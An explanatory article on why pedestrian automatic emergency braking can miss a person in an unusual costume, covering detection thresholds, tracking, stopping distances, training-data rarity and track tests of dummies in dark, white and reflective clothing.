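# When automatic emergency braking misses a pedestrian in an unusual costume, and what the driver's attention changes

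## How automatic emergency braking works and how a missed person stops it

Automatic (or autonomous) emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Software finds vehicles and people in data from a forward-facing camera, radar or both. If it calculates that the car is about to hit one of them, it sounds a warning, then applies the brakes if the driver still does nothing. Carmakers first built AEB to address rear-end crashes and later extended it to pedestrians. By the end of 2023, twenty carmakers had fitted it to at least 95% of their US vehicles, according to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report published by Boursorama.

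Binding performance rules have come more slowly. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted a standard in May 2024 and amended it that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The standard requires all new light vehicles to have AEB, pedestrian AEB and a collision warning. Large manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light in the agency's tests.

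Pedestrian AEB can only act on people its software detects, using a model that engineers trained on many labelled images. The software may miss a person whose clothing or outline was absent from those images. Suppose a car is travelling along a town street at 40 km/h in daylight. A person in a bulky, full-body mascot costume steps off the kerb on the right, 4 m from the path of the car's middle, and walks straight across at 5 km/h. The person reaches that path in 2.9 seconds, while the car covers 32 m. If the car is 32 m away when the person steps out, and it doesn't brake or turn, it hits the person at 40 km/h.

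Apart from the costume, this is an ordinary situation. The layout matches a crossing test in the US federal standard, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR). In that test, an adult mannequin starts 4 m to the right and walks at 5 km/h while the car approaches at any speed from 10 to 60 km/h. The situation also resembles the largest group of pedestrian collisions in the British crash data that Grover, Avery and Knight describe in *The Development of a Consumer Test Procedure for Pedestrian Sensitive AEB*. In those collisions, people crossed from the kerb side, in daylight and fine weather, in front of vehicles travelling at 43 km/h on average. Fewer than half of those vehicles braked.

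### Who is driving, and what counts as a miss

A miss, or false negative, occurs when the system does not report a person who is present, or reports them too late to act. A false positive occurs when the system reports a hazard that is not there, and it may then brake unnecessarily. The forward collision warning is the alert that normally comes before automatic braking.

How much a missed pedestrian matters depends on whether a person or the car is driving. Driving automation is usually described with the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a nearly identical version. The levels are based on who does the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what is on it.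 The examples below come from PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout on the SAE levels.

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who must respond to a person in the road | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver, with warnings and momentary help | The driver | AEB, blind spot warning |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system does one of the two, the driver the other | The driver | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
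| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system does both under supervision | The driver | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, in set conditions | The system; a human takes over when it requests this | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, in set conditions | The system, which can also bring the car to a safe stop alone | Local driverless taxi |
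| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, everywhere | The system | As level 4, in all conditions |

SAE's text excludes AEB from its taxonomy of driving automation because a brief intervention in an emergency is not sustained driving, but the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) lists AEB as an example under level 0. Under either classification, the human driver of a car with AEB and no other automation still has to do all the driving, even if that driver is inattentive. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control switched on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

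The "set conditions" at levels 3 and 4 are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the road, speed, light, weather and traffic for which engineers designed a driving automation feature. The ISO version of the taxonomy, in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, gives the examples of dense traffic on a controlled-access motorway and a mapped-off city centre. AEB is a level 0 function, so it has no ODD in this strict sense. The nearest equivalent is the speed range in the US standard, which requires pedestrian braking to work above 10 km/h and below 73 km/h.

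These limits describe the surroundings and do not normally include clothing. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) gives a sample ODD for a camera-based detector that specifies the weather, type of street and time of day, and excludes certain combinations of street, light and poor image quality. A person in a mascot costume crossing a city street on a clear afternoon falls within this ODD, so a check against it would find no problem and the feature would stay on.

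### From the sensors to the brakes

Automatic emergency braking detects a person on the road and applies the brakes through a series of computations, each using the output of the one before. Manufacturers differ in the details and publish few of them, but most designs follow the same general order.

Automatic emergency braking starts with images from a camera and echoes from a radar, which uses them to derive distance and speed. Neither sensor picks up a person outside the field of view. A pedestrian can be outside it when the car is moving very slowly, because the car is then close by the time the person sets off. At 10 km/h, the pedestrian in the scene would start only 8 m ahead and 4 m to the side, at an angle of about 27 degrees. For this reason, none of the cars in the early trials that Grover and colleagues describe could react in the 10 km/h test. At 40 km/h, the angle is about 7 degrees,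 and the costumed person is in full view of the camera and more than a hundred pixels tall in a typical high-resolution image. The problem at that speed starts with how the system interprets the data.

The detector is a trained neural network that draws a rectangle around each object in the image and attaches a class, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. Researchers grade a detector by comparing its rectangles with ones that human annotators drew. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, use the common rule that a rectangle counts as a hit if its overlap with the true one exceeds half of the area that the two cover together. A costume with a huge head might yield a rectangle around the legs alone, which the benchmark would score as a miss, though a braking system could still use it. If the detector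 draws no rectangle at all, the later steps have no person to work on.

Detectors produce many doubtful rectangles, so designers set a confidence threshold and the software discards everything below it. For illustration, with a threshold of 0.5, the software would keep a detection of a person in a coat scored at 0.9 and discard a detection of a person in a costume scored at 0.3. The rest of the system then receives no sign of the person in the costume, just as if the network had detected nothing.

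The surviving detections pass to a tracker, which links rectangles from one image to the next and treats them as one object with a position, a speed and a direction. If an object vanishes from one image and returns in the next, the tracker continues the track from the object's last known course. But it needs detections to start a track, usually more than one. If the detector misses a person in every image, that person has no track, and the system has no estimate that someone is, for example, walking to the left at 5 km/h.

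Many cars then combine camera and radar data, a step called sensor fusion. A person whom the camera software misses still reflects radar, so the radar offers some protection, but how much depends on the design. If the car brakes for a pedestrian only when the camera confirms one, an unexplained radar echo will not trigger braking. Radar detection can also depend on how closely the echo resembles a person's. Grover and colleagues report that an early version of the European test mannequin reflected radar more strongly than a real pedestrian does, which lowered detection confidence in a Mercedes E-Class but caused no difficulty for other manufacturers' algorithms. Suppliers were also working at the time on radars that recognise the movement of arms and legs. Thick padding could plausibly change both the strength of the echo and the swing of the limbs, but the mannequin trials did not include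 costumes.

The software next predicts whether the car and the person will meet by extending both their courses forward in time. This is hard with pedestrians because they can stop or turn within a step. According to Grover and colleagues, most early systems did not brake until the person was in the car's path or about to enter it. If the car is 1.8 m wide, the walker in the scene enters its path 0.65 seconds before reaching the middle of the bonnet, when the car is 7.2 m away. Braking alone takes a little over 6 m even on an excellent dry surface, so the earlier steps must be complete before the person is in front of the car. If the detector first picks up the person at that moment, the software has no earlier movement to base a prediction on, and the late detection can be almost as bad as none.

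For every object on a collision course the software computes the time to collision:

time to collision = distance to the object ÷ closing speed

Time to collision is the distance to the person divided by the closing speed, which gives the number of seconds left before impact if nothing changes. The US standard uses the same equation to lay out its tests. In its pedestrian tests, the controlled approach begins at a time to collision of 4 seconds, which is 44 m at 40 km/h. In the costume scene, the value is 2.9 seconds when the person steps out, and it falls from there. The car typically issues the warning at one preset value and brakes at a lower one. If the software doesn't detect the person, it has no distance to divide, so it neither warns the driver nor slows the car.

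### How much road the car needs

Once the system has found a person, it still needs distance in which to act. Feifel and colleagues give a simple formula, which they use to decide which pedestrians in a test image are close enough to be critical. Leaving aside two fixed allowances, it reads:

distance = v·t + v²/(2μg)

Here v is the car's speed, t the time the system takes to process the data and start braking, μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The first term is the distance the car travels before the brakes act, which is proportional to speed. The second is the braking distance, which grows with the square of speed. Feifel and colleagues use 0.4 seconds for t and 0.3 for μ, a cautious value for a slippery road. For 30 km/h they calculate 22 m, rounded up and including a 2 m margin and 4 m for the length of car between the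 rear axle and the front.

The table applies the formula without those two additions. Its last two columns replace the slippery road with the test surface required by the US standard, which has a peak friction coefficient of 1.02. No car holds peak friction through a whole stop, and brakes take a moment to build up pressure, so real cars will not quite reach the lower limits in these columns.

| Speed | Processing (0.4 s) | Braking, μ = 0.3 | Total, μ = 0.3 | Time to collision at that distance | Total, μ = 1.02 | Time to collision at that distance |
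|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 3.3 m | 11.8 m | 15.1 m | 1.8 s | 6.8 m | 0.8 s |
| 40 km/h | 4.4 m | 21.0 m | 25.4 m | 2.3 s | 10.6 m | 1.0 s |
| 60 km/h | 6.7 m | 47.2 m | 53.9 m | 3.2 s | 20.5 m | 1.2 s |

In the scene, the car has 32 m. It needs 25.4 m to stop on the slippery road, so the chain can fail for 0.6 seconds and still recover in time. On the dry test surface, this margin is about 1.9 seconds. At 60 km/h, the same pedestrian stepping out 2.9 seconds ahead would give the car 48 m, which is less than it needs to stop on the slippery road even if the detector finds the person in the first image.

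A detection that comes after the reserve has run out can still reduce the impact speed. If the system detects the costumed person when the car is 8 m away on the dry surface, the car travels 4.4 m before the brakes act, brakes over the remaining 3.6 m and hits the person at roughly 26 km/h. With no detection and no action by the driver, it hits the person at 40 km/h.

### One missed frame and fourteen

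Detectors often miss objects, and most misses do no harm. Salvi and colleagues work through a published case in which repeated misses do cause harm. A car approaches another car that has stopped ahead, and its camera-based detector feeds a tracker. The tracker loses the stopped car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive images, or frames. Five more missed frames lead to a crash.

If a car is travelling at 40 km/h and its system processes ten frames a second, the car moves 1.1 m per frame. Missing one frame has no effect, because the tracker fills the gap using earlier frames. Nine missed frames last 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels 10 m. Fourteen last 1.4 seconds, during which it travels nearly 16 m.

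The chance of fourteen misses in a row depends on what causes them. Salvi and colleagues put the rate of missed detections at about 0.23 per frame for an off-the-shelf detector on ordinary driving images. If misses were independent, fourteen in a row would occur about once in 770 million tries. The real chance is much higher, because successive frames are nearly identical and whatever caused a miss in one is usually still there in the next. A passing shadow or a lamp post may hide a pedestrian for a few frames, but a costume stays on for the whole crossing. If a costume raised the chance of a miss to 0.95 per frame (an assumed figure, since nobody has published one for mascots), fourteen misses in a row would occur about half the time even if the misses were independent.

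The costumed pedestrian is also worse off than the stopped car, which had nine frames of grace because the tracker had already found it and could retain its track. If the detector has never found a person, there is no track to retain, so the time available starts with the first step off the kerb and depends only on the distance left. At ten frames a second, the 0.6 seconds to spare on the slippery road are six frames, and the 1.9 seconds on the dry road are nineteen.

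The crossing lasts nearly thirty frames, and the system does not need to recognise the person in all of them. A short run of detections early on, perhaps as the person turns and shows a bare hand or an ordinary pair of shoes, may be enough for the system to start tracking the person and trigger the brakes. Each manufacturer decides how many detections its cars require, which is one reason why a result for one model does not carry over to another.

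### Why the driver gets no warning either

The system warns the driver first and brakes if the warning has no effect, so the braking protects against a driver who is slow to respond. But the warning and the braking usually depend on the same detection, so a system that fails to detect a pedestrian will neither warn the driver nor brake.

The US standard in eCFR describes AEB as a system that detects an imminent collision and controls the brakes, and it describes the forward collision warning as a signal "provided to the vehicle operator by the AEB system". The warning tone must have a pitch of at least 800 hertz, repeat six to twelve times a second and be 15 to 30 decibels louder than the noise in the cabin. The car must turn down or mute its other audio as the tone begins, and a red symbol must light up close to the driver's line of sight. Such an alert can reach a driver who is looking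 at a phone or talking to a passenger. But both the warning and the braking depend on the system detecting an imminent collision, which it fails to do in the costume scene.

No other indicator lights up either. The same standard requires the car to monitor itself for malfunctions, including a sensor covered by dirt or ice, and to notify the driver when it finds one. In the costume scene, the camera is clean, the radar works, and the software runs as written, so there is no malfunction to detect. To the driver, the car behaves as it would on an empty road.

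A needless warning does less harm than needless braking, so a manufacturer may let the warning sound on weaker evidence than the brakes require. A person with middling detection scores might then trigger the warning but not the brakes. This helps in borderline cases, but a person the system doesn't detect at all triggers neither and depends entirely on the driver happening to look up.

### Why designers do not simply lower the threshold

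Lowering the threshold may keep a costumed person whom the system would otherwise discard, but it can also let through more false positives. Researchers routinely measure this trade-off by running a detector at a series of thresholds, recording the share of pedestrians it misses and the number of false positives per image at each, and averaging the miss rates. Feifel and colleagues use a range from one false positive per hundred images to one per image. Over that range, the better detectors in their comparison miss on average about 9 to 11% of reasonably visible pedestrians, and a third to a half of those largely hidden by other objects.

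At ten images a second, one false positive in a hundred images means one every ten seconds. The tracker and the path prediction remove most of them, since an error that appears beside the road for a single frame doesn't trigger the brakes. With a lower threshold, more errors last long enough in the car's path to trigger them. Feifel and colleagues also point out that some false positives are more disruptive than others. A second rectangle around a real pedestrian hardly matters. The damaging ones are what they call ghost detections, which appear at random where there is nobody.

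Braking for a false detection can endanger the people in the car and those behind it. Truck drivers have told US regulators that an overpass's shadow or a guardrail on a bend set off their automatic brakes, according to the trade magazine article Land Line's *NHTSA*. The US standard therefore also tests for this error. A car must drive over a steel plate in the road, and between two parked cars, at 80 km/h without braking sharply on its own. Lowering the detection threshold to catch more pedestrians can make a car fail these tests.

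In the same work, Salvi and colleagues compared several monitors, programs that run beside a detector and flag moments when its output looks unreliable. The most sensitive one, a neural network, flagged hazardous misses in about 0.5% of the images but led to needless interventions in about 77%. Their own monitor kept needless interventions to about 3% but flagged none of the hazardous misses. A monitor is not a threshold, and the figures apply to one detector and one set of images, but both methods involve the same kind of trade-off between missed hazards and needless interventions. Neither monitor's results would be acceptable in a car on sale to the public.

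Lowering the threshold helps only if the missed person still scores higher than most shadows and signposts. A detector that was not trained on images of people in mascot costumes may not score them that high. Suppose it scores a person in a mascot costume at 0.08 and the shadow under a bridge at 0.15. With a threshold of 0.05, it detects both as pedestrians, so the car also brakes for the shadow.

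## Why a trained detector can miss a person who looks unfamiliar

A detector may score a costumed person below the shadow of a bridge because it learned to recognise pedestrians from labelled images, not from a description. Engineers supply many thousands of road images in which annotators have drawn a rectangle around each person. The network produces its own rectangles and scores, a formula called the loss turns its errors into a number, and the training software adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to reduce that number. After many rounds, the weights encode whichever edges, colours and shapes best separated the labelled people from the rest of the images, and the network has no other definition of a pedestrian. A person whose appearance was absent or very rare in those images (an out-of-distribution input) may have too few of these features to score well.

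### What an average hides

Training minimises the average loss over all N examples:

average loss = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) ÷ N

Here ℓ is the loss on one example. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), written by four engineers at the supplier Bosch, lists fourteen reasons why a neural network may be unsafe in a car. Several of them start from this formula. It gives every example the same weight, whereas safety engineers define risk as how often a situation occurs multiplied by how severe the outcome is. A standard loss also doesn't account for which mistakes are dangerous, so it penalizes mistaking a person for road no more than mistaking a bus for a truck.

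Suppose that 1 pedestrian in 10,000 wears a costume, and that engineers test a detector on a million pedestrians. Its recall, the share of people present that it finds, is 99%. That figure is compatible with the following results:

| | Pedestrians | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothing | 999,900 | 989,980 | 9,920 | 99.01% |
| Costume | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 10,000 | 99% |

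If the detector found all 100 costumed people, overall recall would rise by 0.008 percentage points, which is too little for anyone to notice. When Feifel and colleagues trained one design eleven times from different random starting values, even the uncertainty in its average miss rate spanned almost one percentage point.

Costumed pedestrians also have little effect on training, though a larger one than their number alone would give them. With the common cross-entropy loss, each example adds −ln(p) to the total loss, where p is the score the network gives the right answer. An ordinary pedestrian scored at 0.99 adds 0.01, and a costumed one scored at 0.1 adds 2.3, about 230 times as much. If 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in the training data wore a costume, the costumed ones would still account for only about 2% of the total loss from pedestrians. Costumes also differ from one another, so a correction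 that helps the network detect someone dressed as a furry bear may do little for someone in an inflatable dinosaur suit.

A smaller test set of 10,000 pedestrians would contain one costumed person on average, and about 37% of such sets would contain none. Assuming the detector finds 20% of costumed people, engineers would need about 64 of them to measure that recall to within ten percentage points, and so about 640,000 labelled pedestrians. Rare cases are not always difficult, as Abrecht and colleagues note. A person wearing a mascot's head and ordinary jeans may be easy to detect.

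### How few unusual people the training images contain

*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) describes automated vehicles as inherently optimised for routine conditions, because common driving situations dominate the training data. It defines an edge case as a novel or rare situation that will still occur often enough across a full fleet to need specific design attention. Costumes fit this definition because a fleet of millions of cars will meet many mascots in the road at every carnival and Halloween, even though a single driver may never meet one.

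*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of rare sights in driving images. Annotators spent eight months inspecting 423,798 images from eleven established driving datasets for 90 rare classes. Each of the 30 rarest classes appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images open to other researchers, and some appeared in fewer than 50, or at most about one image in 7,000. The classes for people cover construction workers, firefighters, police, medical staff, refuse collectors, people on loading areas, and people with sticks or crutches. There is no class for costumes, so the search did not count them.

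Datasets often lack separate labels even for groups much more common than people in unusual costumes. According to *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), the widely used PIE and JAAD video datasets have no separate labels for elderly people, wheelchair users or children. *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a dataset of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, likewise finds that few other datasets distinguish these people from other pedestrians. People in these groups may well appear in the images, labeled only as "pedestrian", and the detector can learn from them. But without separate labels, engineers cannot calculate how many of them it misses.

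Collecting more examples is slow. For *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017), Huang and Ramanan searched the web for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider" and found 951 usable images of people in unusual and dangerous situations. They needed half of those for testing, so they added computer-generated scenes to the training set. Google's self-driving car project collected examples of costumes more directly, by asking children in Halloween outfits to gather around its parked cars. Waymo's *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015) describes this but gives no figures on whether detection improved.

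### Everything without a label counts as background

A detector also learns from the parts of an image outside the rectangles. Training treats these parts as empty and penalises any detection in them, which teaches the network to ignore lamp posts, hedges and shadows. This is the main protection against false positives.

Training can also teach the network to ignore a costume. If an annotator overlooks a person in a mascot suit, or mistakes the suit for a display figure, the image trains the network to treat such shapes as background. Real display figures have the same effect even when the annotators make no mistake. Embacher and colleagues gave statues of cows, deer, elephants, horses and lions their own classes, but most driving datasets have no label for a plastic cow outside a butcher's shop, so a detector trained on them learns to ignore it. A person in a cow costume looks more like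 that cow than like a person in a coat. No experiment has isolated this effect for costumes, but it follows from how the training works.

Later stages of the software can discard objects in a similar way. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) describes how conventional perception systems often filter out stationary objects, such as a large dumpster blocking the road, as background noise to reduce false positives. The same filter could remove a costumed person waiting motionless at the kerb, along with the early detections that a tracker needs.

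### Legs, outline and posture

A costume also hides the features that the network did learn. Several researchers assume that these include a typical human shape. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) assumes that convolutional neural networks, the usual kind for images, rely on that shape. It proposes a camera that recognises the fabric of clothing instead, to find disaster victims whose outline is unclear. *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval* (2025) uses a detector that looks for body joints because ordinary detectors often miss people who are lying down or have fallen. Both papers mention these weaknesses only in passing and don't measure them.

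Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured which features matter. They ran eight detectors on 34,720 street images from 31 European cities. Five of the detectors were built for pedestrians, and three were versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector. The images contained 194,909 pedestrians at least 60 pixels tall, each with 17 marked joints and a note of whether each joint was visible. The researchers then compared miss rates between groups. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of all pedestrians on average, a high figure partly because many were small or half hidden. The differences between groups were as follows:

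| Feature | Average rise in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A hip, knee or ankle is hidden | 21.1 |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist is hidden | 12.2 |
| An eye, ear or the nose is hidden | 4.7 |
| Legs are straight and together, not bent or apart | 6.8 |
| Arms are straight, not bent | 4.9 |
| The person is side-on, not facing away | 6.3 |
| The person is side-on, not facing the car | 3.0 |

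The legs matter most for detection and the face least. If this carries over to costumes, a foam body that reaches the ankles should cause more misses than a giant head worn over jeans. A padded suit that keeps the wearer's legs close together would add to the problem, as would crossing in front of the car, because the wearer is then side-on to it. The differences in detection due to posture and direction kept the same sign when the researchers looked only at people more than 110 pixels tall, so they are not confined to distant figures.

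The comparison with costumes has limits. In the street images, a parked car or another pedestrian often hid the legs, leaving fewer pixels of the person to detect. A costume leaves the whole figure in view but changes its surface and outline, which might make the person easier or harder to detect. The effect of hiding a body part also depends heavily on the network. Hiding the left ankle raised the miss rate by 32.9 points for the largest YOLOv12 model but by only 6.4 points for Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate detector tested.

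Rarity alone doesn't explain the misses either. Straight arms were three times as common as bent ones in these images, yet the detectors missed people with straight arms more often. People facing away were the smallest of the three direction groups and had the lowest miss rate. A bent arm may make a person's outline more distinctive. A costume is distinctive too, but it makes the wearer stand out from the street without making them look more like a person.

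Studies have also found that detectors do worse on children. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* reports a test of eight detectors on more than 8,000 images, in which accuracy was almost 20% higher for adults than for children. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, found the same tendency in a driving simulator, where they could change the pedestrian and the fog separately. They used DETR, a detector that relates all parts of an image to one another. In clear weather, its recall differed by up to 9.5 points between body sizes and was lowest for children. In the densest fog, the gap was 5 points, though detection was worse overall. The gap disappeared for pedestrians close to the car.

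In real photographs, Pathiraja and colleagues first found that DETR detected people with lighter skin more often. When they kept only images in which everyone had a similar skin tone, the result for recall reversed. A simple comparison of photographs can't show which feature caused a miss, because photographs differ in too many ways at once. A sound test of costumes would have to put the same person in the same place with and without the costume. The simulator could not do this because it offers about 50 ready-made pedestrians and few ways to change their clothes. The researchers suspect that the type and colour of clothes, umbrellas and raincoats affect detection, but they had no data on this.

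None of these studies tested costumes. The claim that a costume raises the miss rate is an inference from the effects of changes in legs, outline and posture, and the size of the effect is unknown. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested production cars with a mannequin in different clothing, but the clothing was dark or reflective.

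### Low scores and wrong classes

The detector often produces a rectangle for an unfamiliar person, but with a score too low to pass the threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues showed how common this is among ordinary pedestrians by running each detector at several thresholds. The table gives the miss rates for four of the detectors and the average of all eight.

| Detector | No threshold | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
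|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |
| Average of eight | 6.8% | 22.5% | 30.6% | 47.5% |

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the average detector missed 30.6% of pedestrians. For more than three-quarters of those it missed, it had drawn a rectangle in roughly the right place, though some of these rectangles were there by chance. Most misses in this test still happened because the rectangle's confidence score fell below the threshold, and a costume that lowers the score moderately would cause more of these misses.

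Detecting the last few people close to the car comes with many ghost detections. Feifel and colleagues examined 348 clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 m. Even with the threshold at 0.01, seven of their 44 detectors missed one of them. At the threshold that left the fewest nearby people undetected, even the design with the fewest ghost detections produced about one for every two images.

The network may also give a high score to the wrong class. Many detectors convert their raw scores s into shares that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

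share of class i = e^(sᵢ) ÷ (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_k))

Suppose a person in a dog costume gets raw scores of 1 for "person", 3 for "dog" and 2 for "background". The shares are then 9%, 67% and 24%. The formula divides the full 100% among the listed classes, so an input that fits none of them well can still receive a high share for one. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading these shares as the probability that the network is right, because the list of classes is fixed and a road can contain things that are not on it. Confidence scores are often poorly calibrated even on familiar inputs, and calibration worsens on inputs unlike the training data. A 67% share for "dog" is therefore less reliable when the input is a person in a costume than when it is an ordinary dog.

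People can also design patterns to hide a wearer from a detector, but that is a different problem because it is a deliberate attack on the network.

### Nothing, something else, or too late

For the rest of the braking system, these failures lead to three outcomes:

| Outcome | What the later steps receive | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing detected | No object and no track | No, unless radar alone can trigger the brakes |
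| Detected as something else | An object with the wrong class | Only if the design brakes for that class and predicts a collision |
| Detected late | A person, with less road left | Yes, if any road is left, but perhaps not enough to avoid the impact |

Misclassifying an object can be harmless. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop. If the network classifies it as another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops. Similarly, a car that classifies a costumed person as a cyclist may well brake. But if it classifies the person as a traffic cone or an advertising figure, the software may predict that the object will stay beside the road, and therefore not brake.

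The class that the software assigns to a person also affects the path it predicts for them, and a class that keeps changing can be as bad as none. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car failed to stop for a pedestrian its sensors had registered, and killed her. According to an account that Pathiraja and colleagues quote, the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time.

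The effect of a late detection depends on how slippery the road is. If the system detects the costumed person in the 40 km/h scene one second after their first step off the kerb, the car still stops in time on the dry test surface, but on the slippery road it hits them at about 19 km/h.

Abrecht and colleagues describe this sequence using the vocabulary of ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. The costume is the triggering condition. It exposes an insufficiency in the network, which never trained on anything similar, so the network produces a wrong output, such as omitting the rectangle around the pedestrian. Whether this error leads to dangerous behaviour depends on the later steps and on the distance left to brake.

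### Why more frames may not rescue the detection

Two detectors can have the same 20% recall on single images but differ in how often they miss the same person in every frame. On the dry road, the car in the scene can miss the pedestrian in nineteen frames and still stop. If a detector has an 80% chance of missing any costumed person in each frame, independently of earlier frames, it misses the person in all nineteen about 1.4% of the time. If it instead always detects one costume in five and never detects the other four, it misses the person in all nineteen frames 80% of the time.

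Costumes probably lie somewhere between these extremes. If half of them had a miss rate of 95% per frame and the other half 65%, the average would still be 80%, but the detector would miss about 19% of costumed people in all nineteen frames. Nearly all of these people would be wearing the costumes that are harder to detect.

From frame to frame, the person grows larger in the image, their legs open and close, and the background shifts. Small changes like these can make a detector find an object only sporadically or make its score swing, which is a form of what Abrecht and colleagues call brittleness. This can help a costumed person, because a single stride may lift the score above the threshold. But one detection is usually not enough to start a track, and the costume stays the same in every frame. If one car misses a person in that costume, other cars running the same software are likely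 to miss them too.

### Whether larger models and image-text data narrow the gap

A bigger network trained on the same data does not seem to help much. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested a small and a large version of YOLOv12, both trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. At a threshold of 0.25, the large version missed 18.9% of pedestrians and the small one 19.8%. Both missed pedestrians more often when their legs were straight and together, by 12.1 points for the large version and 11.4 for the small one. DETR was also trained on COCO, which contains more than 260,000 labelled people, and still did worse on children in the simulator.

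Training on more relevant data has a clearer effect. After 25 more rounds of training on city pedestrians, the small YOLOv12 lost 20.9 points when the left ankle was hidden, down from 32.7. But its overall miss rate at the same threshold rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. Cascade R-CNN, which had the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between groups, came from a project that trains on several large and varied datasets before specialising in street scenes. It also has a different architecture, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from the data.

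Image-text models are more promising for costumes. They learn from pictures paired with written descriptions, often gathered from the web, where photographs of mascots and Halloween outfits are far more common than in driving footage. *Semantic-Drive* used such a model to identify the dumpster in the road without a training label for that class, but this was one of two examples chosen for illustration. Embacher and colleagues tested more broadly whether models could find all images of each rare class in their collection. Searching with text worked better than searching with example pictures, and further training on driving images improved the results significantly, but they still judged the performance unsatisfactory.

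That test involved sorting stored images. In a moving car, the model must also be fast, because a late prediction can be equivalent to a false one, according to Abrecht and colleagues. On the slippery road at 40 km/h, a model that recognised the mascot correctly but took a second longer than the assumed processing time would exceed the 0.6 seconds to spare.

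## What track tests with different clothing have found

Track tests measure how a whole car responds to a pedestrian dummy, whereas detector studies produce only a box and a confidence score for each pedestrian detected in stored images. Testers drive a production car towards the dummy without braking and record whether the car warns, slows and stops. They can change the dummy's clothes and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with street photographs. Two US organisations have published such tests, both at 40 km/h, with dark, white and reflective clothing. There appears to be no published track test of a costumed figure. The closest evidence comes from these tests of ordinary clothing, which show that it can prevent some production cars from braking at night.

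### Reflective strips on black clothes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, tested three small SUVs from 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Kidd and Spivey had an adult dummy cross in front of each car at night, from either the near or far side of the road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 cm wide at the joints and along the limbs. The jacket and strips were retroreflective, so they shone in headlights by sending light back towards its source. Strips at the joints help human drivers quickly recognise a person walking by the pattern of movement. The crosswalk lighting was set to 0, 10 or 20 lux; US federal guidance recommends 20.

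The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs and the CX-5 in 88% of its 59. The Forester hit it once in 53. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average share of its speed that each car lost before reaching the dummy. These are the results with low-beam headlights:

| Car | Added light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
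|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clothing made the clearest difference for the CX-5. At 20 lux, with the dummy in black, the car slowed by 84%, enough to bring 40 km/h down to about 6. When the testers added strips to the same black clothes, it did not slow at any light level. The CR-V did not slow for the strips either, but without added light it also did not slow for the plain black clothes, so only its runs on the lit crosswalk are evidence about the strips.

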